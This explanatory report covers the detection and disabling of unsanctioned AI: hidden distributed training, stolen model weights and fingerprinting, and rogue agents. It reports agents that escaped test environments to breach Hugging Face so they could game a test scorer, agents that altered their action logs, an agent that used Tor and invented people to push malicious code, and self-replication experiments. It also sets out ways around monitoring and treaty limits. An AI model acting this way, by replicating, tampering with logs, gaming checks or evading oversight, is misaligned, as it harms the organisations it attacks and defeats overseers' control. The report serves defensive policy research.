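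Some readers think the danger is exaggerated. They argue that spies would probably discover the project, and that most of its chips would wear out after about five years and be hard to replace. The chips' lifespan matters if the project needs more than a decade. Searchers might also find the sites where the chips are kept. At 10,000 per site, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need 150 sites. If searchers had a 1% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have a 78% chance of finding at least one.

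### Training one model across many small sites

An evader could use much smaller sites than that. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman, who works at MIRI, modelled a developer who keeps all sites below that limit and connects them over ordinary broadband.

Normally, the chips training a model exchange data constantly over very fast connections. In the method Rahman studied, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then average their changes, which they compress before sending. For a model with 160 billion parameters at two bytes each, sending a full set of changes over a 100-megabit connection would take about seven hours. Compressing them by a factor of 150, as in Rahman's model, cuts that to about three minutes.

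Spreading the work out makes it less efficient, mainly because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them wastes some of the training. Each site's limited memory also forces the developer to train a smaller model than would be ideal. Rahman's results allow up to about two years for each run:

| Operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Ideal single-site run giving the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
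| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (as for Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first row is the most worrying for MIRI's agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, because a developer could break that rule with two small sites. In the last row, the developer pays $3.8 billion for a model that a much smaller run could have matched. Rahman thinks the last column is somewhat too pessimistic, because developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

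The largest run in the table uses about 75,000 H100s. A single site with about 2,000 H100s could do the same number of operations in two years using 8-bit numbers. It would draw only around 2 megawatts, so satellites might well miss it. A developer worried mainly about satellites would therefore do better with one or a few medium-sized sites than with tiny ones. The advantage of tiny sites is that each one is legal. Rahman notes in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that if inspectors found a site, its owner could deny doing anything forbidden.

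The figures for the largest runs are extrapolations. The biggest model publicly trained this way, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The first row is much closer to what researchers have already done.

### Finding the small sites

Rahman also rated ways to expose such a network, separately for private groups and for states:

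| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

The scores are judgements, since nobody has tried the measures against a real network. Monitoring traffic scores badly because a site can exchange encrypted data at less than 40 megabits a second, slower than an average American home connection. Limiting internet speeds scores highly against private groups, but Rahman does not recommend it because it would affect everybody else too.

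A registry is more promising because spreading out training takes more chips, and so more traceable purchases. Rahman expects investigators in a market economy to notice a private group spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware. A state could hide the spending more easily, and a two-site network costing $1.6 million might not attract attention anywhere.

To close a gap in its original rule, MIRI now proposes that owners also register any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Fifty A100s, an older Nvidia chip, have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but more than three times as much memory, so under the original rule an unregistered site could hold a much larger model. The memory limit would force an evader using such chips to use about five times as many sites. Rahman's paper says this would raise the cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations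 by about half, while the MIRI article says it would nearly double the cost of training a frontier-scale model.

More sites mean more technicians who might report the project. According to the MIRI article, a network would probably need tens of thousands of sites, and it would be impossible to guarantee that nobody involved would talk. The largest run in the table uses only 4,706 sites, and the memory limit would not raise that number, because each site has just 16 H100s. The run of 10²⁵ operations uses 34 sites, and even five times as many would be 170, which a small, trusted team might be able to look after.

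Inspectors would need leads to decide which buildings to search. The US and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. If 4,706 of a million possible buildings contained chips, inspectors choosing at random at that rate would have about a 16% chance of finding even one of them in two years. Evidence at one site might lead inspectors to others. But with the newest methods, training can continue after some sites are lost, so Rahman recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once.

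## Copied model weights

Unlike even a network of tiny training sites, stored weights need no chips, electricity or people until somebody runs them. The best chance of noticing an illicit copy is therefore usually while somebody is making it.

### File sizes and transfer times

Some of the largest models now fit on a portable drive. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the file takes up 1.56 terabytes.

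A file's size also depends on how precisely it stores each parameter. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, has only 753 billion parameters but takes up almost as much space as Kimi K3, because it uses two bytes for each parameter while Kimi K3 uses little more than half a byte. Reducing the precision, known as quantization, can make a model much smaller with some loss of quality. Willison (2026) got very good results from a version of Qwen3.6-27B that quantization had cut from 55.6 to 16.8 gigabytes.

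The time needed to copy a file over a network is the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed. The table uses file sizes from Willison's blog and assumes the copy uses the whole connection.

| Model | File size | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 893 GB | 20 hours | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
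| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 167 GB | 3.7 hours | 22 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.6 GB | 74 minutes | 7 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Qwen3.6-27B, quantized | 16.8 GB | 22 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 seconds |

At slower speeds, the owner has time to react. If the owner cuts the connection after an hour, a thief copying a file the size of Kimi K3 at 100 megabits a second has only 3% of it, but a thief copying at 10 gigabits a second finished 39 minutes before the cutoff. The owner therefore needs an automatic alarm or a strict limit on outgoing data, because someone who reads the logs the next morning will be too late.

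A strict enough bandwidth limit would make copying weights over the network impractically slow. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how inspectors could monitor a data centre whose operator they don't trust. If they could hold unmonitored traffic to 5 kilobits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, and copying out Kimi K3 would take about 79 years.

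These measures protect only the first copy. A thief who has the file can duplicate it on private drives, where nobody else logs the copying, and the owner may never learn that the duplicates exist.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and CyberScoop reported that people could soon download the model through several torrents. Torrent users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to disconnect.

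The four versions of LLaMA together have about 117 billion parameters, or 235 gigabytes at two bytes each. The full set would take a little over five hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. If each person who had it passed on one copy every five hours or so, there would have been more than 10,000 copies after three days. Nobody knows the actual number, which makes it harder to find and disable every copy.

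Three days after the leak, Meta began asking websites to remove the model. Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models, complied. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, where programmers share code, about a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and users' copies of it, 403 repositories in all.

The response was quick and thorough, but llama-dl contained a script for downloading the weights from somewhere else. GitHub had removed 403 sets of instructions for downloading the model, and the notice did not affect the torrents. The removals may have deterred some casual users. In a June letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors", and asked what it had done to track where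 the model had gone.

Acting faster might not have helped much. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released the model WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and reuploaded it elsewhere.

Meta soon had little reason to keep looking for leaked copies of LLaMA, because people who wanted a model like it could legally download a better one. Meta said after the leak that it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). On 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, it released Llama 2. It had trained the new model on 40% more data, and it let most businesses use it.

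The same thing could happen to a model stolen today. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the model was already scoring close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on an index that combines several tests, while the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Moonshot promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights too.

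A hunt would make more sense if the stolen model had a dangerous ability that no openly released model had. Even then, open models might soon catch up. Willison quotes Anthropic's results from a September 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed a difficult kind of software attack in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, released in June, never succeeded.

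The LLaMA leak is also an imperfect guide to theft. Meta had already given the weights to outside researchers, and whoever leaked them wanted everyone to have them. The case shows how hard it is to remove a file that thousands of people want, but we can learn little from it about finding a thief who keeps one copy secret. The owner would have fewer copies to find, but no public link would alert them to the theft.

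There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft or leak of a leading company's weights from 2025 or 2026. The closest case was a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by two OpenAI models acting on their own. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that they were looking for information that would help them on a test, not for other models' weights. The lack of known thefts is only slightly reassuring, since a victim might not notice a theft and might prefer not to announce one.

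### Recognising a stolen model in use

If a thief sells access to a stolen model, or uses it where outsiders can send it questions, the owner has a second chance to detect the theft. The owner can test whether a suspicious model is a copy by looking for a fingerprint, a pattern that the original has and unrelated models lack. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, while others are marks that the owner adds on purpose, which researchers often call watermarks.

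The word "watermark" can also mean a hidden pattern in a model's text. For many of these watermarks, the owner adjusts the software that chooses each word so that it slightly favours a secret set of words. Such watermarks are not much help against theft, because a thief who has only the weights will run the model with different software.

A useful fingerprint has to survive changes to the model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists four common ones:

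- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data
- quantization
- pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little
- merging, which combines the weights with those of another model

People make these changes for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to medical questions or making it fit on a smaller machine, so a thief who knows nothing about fingerprints might still damage one.

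*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test for copied models that doesn't require a mark in the original. The researchers search for a prompt that makes the original model consistently choose one word over another across a list of word pairs. They give the same prompt to a suspect model and check how many of its choices match. For two original models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the test identified 88 to 98% of fine-tuned or quantized versions and wrongly matched at most 0.6% of unrelated models. It did almost as well when the researchers could see only the model's text and not the underlying probabilities. It also identified 64 of 70 merged models.

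These results are good enough for checking one suspected copy but less useful for a wide search. Suppose that ten out of 10,000 online services run a stolen model. A test that recognises 90% of copies and wrongly matches 0.6% of other services would flag nine of the ten and about 60 services that don't run it, so only 13% of the matches would be real. Most of the false-alarm rates in the study were zero, so a real search might do better, but a trial would need thousands of unrelated models to show that the rate was low enough.

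Implanted marks have a more mixed record. *KinGuard* (2026) trains a model on private stories about family relationships and later checks whether a suspect model's output reflects them. Its fingerprint survived fine-tuning on three public data sets better than those of competing methods, and retention stayed close to 100% after the model was merged with one specialised in mathematics. In the same tests, fine-tuning completely erased Chain&Hash, an earlier kind of mark that relies on secret questions with fixed answers.

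*KinGuard*'s result for merging is better than some others. *FPEdit* (2025), which changes a small number of parameters so that ordinary-looking questions get a secret answer, found no false matches. But its mark became less reliable as the researchers mixed in more of an unmarked model, which they considered a basic problem for marks added after training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks survived quantization and, in most models, fine-tuning.

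Each of these groups tested its own method against changes it had chosen. Chain&Hash failed when others tested it, so the newer methods may also do worse once outsiders try to break them. The tests mostly used small models, and a determined thief would probably work harder to remove a mark than someone adapting a model for ordinary use.

Investigators who have the file itself can use a more direct method. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) calculates a fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues of certain weight matrices, which are large tables of parameters. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions. If a thief disguises a matrix W by rotating or reordering it, the result is PWQ, where P and Q are the rotations or reorderings, and it has exactly the same singular values as W. Smaller changes, such as an error E added by quantization,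 move each singular value by at most the largest singular value of E.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method still works well after a model has been quantized, pruned or fine-tuned. They also designed it to prevent false claims, in which someone claims another company's model as their own by finding questions that happen to produce a match. That protection would matter in court, but investigators would first have to obtain the suspect file, for example by seizing a server.

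A match over the internet can wrongly suggest that a model's weights were copied, even when the fingerprint works. Willison describes a market, mostly in China, in which resellers offer cheap access to AI models by passing customers' requests through accounts that may rely on free trials or stolen credit cards. Such a service would match the owner's fingerprint because it uses the owner's model on the owner's machines. The owner could check by sending the service an unusual question and searching its own logs for it. If the question turns up there, the problem is account fraud, and the owner can close the accounts.

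A fingerprint normally identifies the model, not the individual copy, so it doesn't show who took the weights or how many other copies exist. Owners could give each authorised recipient a differently marked version, which would at least show whose copy had leaked. This might have helped Meta trace its 2023 leak, provided the mark survived and the recipients did not compare their versions to find the marks.

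### Hunting the machines instead of the file

Nobody can prove that the last copy of a model is gone. An inspector can fill a drive with random data and read it all back, which shows that the drive has no room left for the model. But this works only on drives that somebody hands over. Investigators would probably miss a spare copy on an unplugged drive, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that no copy exists.

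Searchers can do more about the machines that run the weights and the services that sell access to them. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory would take about 20 H100s, and a thief would have to buy those chips, rent them or break into somebody else's. A company selling access needs customers, so investigators can probably find it and test its model. Seven companies offered Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, and all of them were easy to find. A group that ran a stolen model privately would avoid that exposure but would still need the chips.

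Smaller models weaken this approach. In August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B came within one point of GLM-5.2 on the same combined index, although GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many parameters. Models with similar scores on one index can still differ greatly in what they can do. Willison considers 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably powerful laptop. Searchers looking for a stolen model of that size would have no unusual chip purchase to trace. They would also have no service to test if its user never offered it to anyone else.

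## AI agents running without an owner's permission

How easy a rogue agent is to stop depends largely on where its model runs. Some agents send requests to a model on an AI company's servers, and the company can stop answering them. Others run their own copy of a model's weights, so somebody has to find the machines before shutting them down.

The evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests and several 2026 incidents in which agents being tested by a company or government attacked real organisations. The published accounts of these incidents do not describe any agent setting up its own weights on outside machines, so the incidents are better evidence about agents that depend on a company's servers.

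### METR's threat model

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the danger of AI agents running without an owner's permission in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

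An agent could earn money by doing paid work online, or get it through fraud or theft. It could then rent chips from a cloud company or buy them through a shell company. An agent without money could break into machines that already have suitable chips, or use somebody else's cloud account. Renting or stealing computing power is probably easier than buying chips, because a buyer also has to pay people to install them.

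METR judged that hidden clusters of chips would be impractical to shut down, although its researchers disagreed about how large a population of agents could become. This is plausible for small clusters, which are hard to spot from outside. But an agent cannot deliver the chips or connect them to a power supply itself, so it would need people to do this, and they might tell others about the cluster.

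Since 2024, models have copied themselves from server to server in tests, and agents have broken into real companies. Meanwhile, AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first listed self-replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version of its policy no longer does. OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that does not delay a model's release.

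METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents of early 2026 could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment if the company whose machines it was using had actively investigated. Investigators would have fewer advantages against an agent that had moved to machines outside the company, because they would not own those machines or know which ones to examine.

### Tests of self-replication

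Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the most direct test so far. They put an agent on one server and a website with a security flaw on another, then told the agent to break into the second server, copy a model and its software there, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. They did more than 1,000 runs, using four common types of flaw.

The Qwen models in the test are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and they copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not do that, because their weights stay on their companies' servers. They copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. These are the results for the first target:

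| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The rates are rough because there were so few runs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 50% for GPT-5.4 and from about 65 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the improvement within each family was fast and too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Claude Opus 4.

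The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to the US, Finland and India in turn. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers stopped it after the third copy. In separate tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time at the first step of a chain, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps, though a real agent could keep trying.

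The targets were very easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw, kept its login details where the agent could find them, and lacked ordinary defences such as software that detects intruders. The researchers also told the agent where the target was and made sure the target had the right chips. They think the main obstacle on the real internet would probably be finding servers that are both vulnerable and able to run the model.

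The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the component skills separately. Its benchmark, RepliBench, covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping access. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives the latest results, based on 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

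The models did best at the early steps, such as buying computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep access. AISI considered them unlikely to replicate in real conditions, and had not seen any model try to do so spontaneously. The tasks simulate outside services such as payment processors where possible, and AISI does not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate in practice.

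Copying has since become easier for the best models. In the Palisade test, Claude Opus 4.6 gained full control of the target in 35 runs and had a working copy there in 29 of them. The test did not measure whether the copy could survive attempts to remove it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies from 2025 and found weak evidence in one that models could replicate on their own, and weak evidence against this in the other. Neither showed an agent replicating for long without help while also having to acquire resources and avoid detection. The Palisade experiment does not show this either, because the agent never had to pay for anything and nobody was trying to catch it.

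These tests may already understate what models can do. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag holds for replication, a model that anyone can download would have matched Claude Opus 4.6 at it between June and September 2026.

### How many copies 100 chips could run

An agent that runs its own weights needs enough chips to hold them in memory. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, so Air and colleagues ran it on two H100s. At two per copy, a hundred H100s could run 50 copies.

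The table repeats the calculation for other open-weight models. For GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2, it uses the parameter counts in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and assumes one byte per parameter. For Qwen3.6-27B and Kimi K3, it uses the file sizes given in the previous section.

| Model | Parameters | Size of weights | H100s per copy | Copies on 100 H100s |
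|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 56 GB | 1 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 119 GB | 2 | 50 |
| GLM-4.7 | 358 billion | 358 GB | 5 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 13 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 20 | 5 |

These figures are slightly optimistic for the agent. A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and H100s usually come in servers of eight. If each copy had to use whole servers, 100 chips would run six copies of Kimi K2 or four of Kimi K3.

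But one copy of a model can handle many requests at once, as copies in commercial AI services do, so fifty copies of Qwen3.5-122B might run several hundred agents, though each would work more slowly. Even a site with 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would let someone keep unregistered, could run eight copies of that model, though it could not run Kimi K3 at the size in the table.

Running costs could be a bigger problem for the agent than space. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, running 50 copies of Qwen3.5-122B, each on two H100s, would cost $2.2 million to $3.5 million a year. A single copy of Qwen3.6-27B, on a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, would cost $24 to $48 a day.

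### What searchers could see

A working agent leaves traces with several different organisations, and most of the traces have innocent explanations.

| Trace | Who might notice it | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| A new cloud account, or a sudden rise in chip use | Cloud company | A growing business |
| Payments for chips or services | Banks, payment companies, sellers | An ordinary customer |
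| Large file transfers, or scans for weak servers | Network operators, server owners | Routine AI work, or a human hacker |
| Requests to a model, and its replies | The company that provides the model | A customer doing security research |
| Break-ins, fake identities, strange messages | Victims | A human criminal |

Air and colleagues found no fixed pattern that a searcher could look for. Their agents moved the files in several ways and set up each copy slightly differently. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so the 119 gigabytes of weights must have moved at an average of at least 260 megabits a second. That would be conspicuous on many home connections, but companies that work with AI routinely make transfers like this.

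An investigator would probably have to combine several weak signals. A cloud company might see nothing odd about a new customer renting two H100s. It would have more reason to look if the customer had paid with a stolen card and a server owner had reported an attack from the rented machine. The rental, payment and attack records belong to different organisations, often in different countries.

### How long agents went unnoticed in 2026

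The best-documented incident is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents on difficult cybersecurity problems when they got out of their test environment. OpenAI later said that the models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

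The first entry below comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the others from Forlini.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents moving through its network. Staff decide not to stop the test |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
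| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

Some OpenAI staff saw a warning 11 days before the main attack and knew that agents had caused it. They had completed the "find" step of the kill chain but decided not to take the "engage" step. After the attack, OpenAI took another week to discover its own part in it.

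This delay is compatible with METR's finding about rogue deployments, because that finding assumes the company is actively investigating, and OpenAI seems not to have suspected its own agents for most of the week. It found the evidence about a day after the alert on 19 July.

Hugging Face noticed sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its security system exposed the break-in by combining several warning signs. The company then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or whether that model ran on a provider's servers, so it could not know which company to ask to cut them off.

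Anthropic took much longer to discover that its models had gained access to real organisations. *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* (McCann, 2026) reports that the models gained access in April, during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and had verified three incidents by the next day. It found them by reviewing records of more than 141,000 test runs, according to Fortune (2026).

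AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident that AISI itself had that month, during a cybersecurity test for which it had deliberately given agents internet access. In ten of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

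The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed it when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Dedicated monitoring can be much faster. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the contact within 15 minutes and a person was looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours.

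The time before anyone noticed the agents ranged from minutes to about three months. It seems to have depended more on whether somebody was watching than on how well the agents hid. These are only the incidents that came to light, so agents that hid better may be missing.

### Agents that depend on a provider

When a company runs the model behind an agent, it can stop the agent quickly once it knows what the agent is doing. OpenAI switched off the unreleased model after discovering the Hugging Face attack, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. It did not need to find every server the agents had broken into, because the agents could not act without the model. The passwords the agents had stolen and any changes they had made to other companies' systems still had to be dealt with separately.

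The provider also has the best evidence. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of the agents' actions, including the models' written reasoning. Forlini reports that the agents had also exchanged 70,000 messages on their improvised board. The investigators could work out from these records why agents had joined the attack and which ones had coordinated it.

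Monitoring a model's written reasoning can be particularly effective. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes.

Providers may not always be able to rely on these records. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered the logs of their actions, although they were trying to fool the test's scorer. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, but recommends treating the systems that record the models' actions as critical security infrastructure.

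Investigators lose most of these advantages when an agent runs on its own copy of the model weights. Its reasoning stays on its own machine, so they cannot read it until they find and seize that machine, and no company can switch off every copy at once.

An agent that starts on a provider's servers might also leave behind others that don't need the provider. In the Palisade test, Claude and GPT models set up working copies of Qwen. If Anthropic or OpenAI had closed the original agent's account, the Qwen copies could have kept running. They would have been less capable than the agent that created them, but much harder to cut off. A provider that finds such an agent needs to check what it has installed elsewhere, preferably within the hour or so the agent needs to make a copy.

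### Whether agents could stay hidden

The best reason to expect self-hosted agents to survive is that they can copy themselves faster than companies detect them. Air and colleagues compare the agents' replication time of 30 to 60 minutes with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, a figure from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. A population of agents holds steady if each copy makes an average of one working successor before somebody removes it. Each copy would need to succeed only once in ten days if removal took that long, or once in three days if owners removed every copy within three days, roughly the time AISI's agents were active.

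A capable agent could easily run without an owner's permission, as long as it can find suitable servers. The supply of vulnerable machines with the right chips, which is still small, would then limit its growth. The agent could rent machines instead, but it would have to pay for them.

Moving between servers and breaking into them would also expose agents, especially unskilled ones. At the third step of the Palisade chain, Qwen3.5-122B took full control of 90 servers but produced only six working copies, or one for every 15 break-ins. Each break-in could leave evidence for the server's owner to find. Claude Opus 4.6 needed only 1.2 break-ins per copy, so searchers will probably have fewer failures to learn from as agents improve.

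An agent that earns money exposes itself to more people who could notice it, such as customers or, if it commits fraud, victims. It might also have to pass identity checks, open accounts and talk to people who could become suspicious. The software maintainer in AISI's incident rejected the agent's code even after several invented people had supported it. A less experienced person might have accepted it, and AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

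Agents that work together also leave more evidence for investigators. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, and investigators could have found them the same way. Agents that stopped communicating would be harder to link to one another, but they would lose much of the benefit of having many copies.

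The incidents are only partial evidence of how well an agent could hide if that were its main goal. In both the OpenAI and AISI cases, the agents were mostly trying to complete a task or trick an automatic scorer, and took risks to do it. An agent whose main goal was to keep running might avoid break-ins, take small amounts of ordinary work and never contact another copy. But METR found that agents were markedly weaker at tasks requiring stealth or an understanding of their opponents than at software work that is easy to check.

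A single cautious agent could plausibly stay hidden for months. If it ran Qwen3.6-27B on one rented chip and earned its $24 to $48 a day honestly, neither the cloud company nor its customers would have much reason to investigate. It would also have little computing power for doing serious harm.

A large and growing population of agents would be much harder to hide than a small one, because it would need more chips, more money and probably more break-ins. Somebody would probably notice it within days or weeks. But noticing it would not reveal where all the copies were, and removing them could take years, as it did with the Conficker worm.

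## Disabling what has been found

Once searchers have found an unsanctioned AI system, they need somebody who can stop it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that this may be neither the model's developer nor its owner. Measures with a wider reach stop more copies but also harm more bystanders. The speeds in this table are rough, because nobody has tried most of the measures against an AI system.

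| Measure | Who can order it | Speed | What it breaks | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an account or withdraw a model | AI or cloud company | Minutes, once staff decide | One customer's service, or every user's | Copies elsewhere, stolen passwords |
| Seize or switch off a server | Its owner, or police with a warrant | Minutes if the owner is willing, otherwise days or more | Other programs on the machine | Copies and backups elsewhere |
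| Shut down a data centre | Its operator, perhaps under a court order | Hours if the operator is willing, otherwise days or more | Every customer in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| Isolate a network | Internet carriers and exchanges | Unclear, because many companies must act together | Internet access for everyone on the network | The running system, and any connection they miss |
| Disrupt the internet or electronics worldwide | Governments | About a day for some internet measures | Hospitals, payments, power supplies | Stored or shielded copies |

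### Accounts, servers and buildings

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the victim and the AI company, OpenAI, could each handle only part of the response. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they entered its systems. That protected Hugging Face's machines, but the model behind the agents stayed available for another week. OpenAI then identified other organisations whose publicly exposed login details the agents had used.

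Some companies now sell tools for the narrowest kind of shutdown. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the agent's credentials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. MuleSoft says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the tool presumably cannot block a password the agent has stolen from someone else.

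An owner can switch off a server in seconds, but that also erases its working memory, which might contain the addresses of other copies of the AI system. Investigators who want to find those copies would often do better to disconnect the server from the network first, save the memory and then cut the power.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if the US had to stop an escaped AI system tomorrow by cutting power to a whole data centre, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. In the paper's hypothetical example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version.

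If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court. Even then, disconnecting the building from the electricity grid might not shut the AI system down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Officials would therefore need the operator's help, or people inside the building, to shut down the backup supply.

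Closing a site with 10,000 H100s to stop an agent running on two would also switch off 5,000 times as much computing power as necessary. A court order might come too late as well. In the Palisade test, agents took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves, so if an order took a day, an agent could move at least 24 times, provided it found enough suitable machines. Colgan and colleagues accept that switching off the hardware is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can act.

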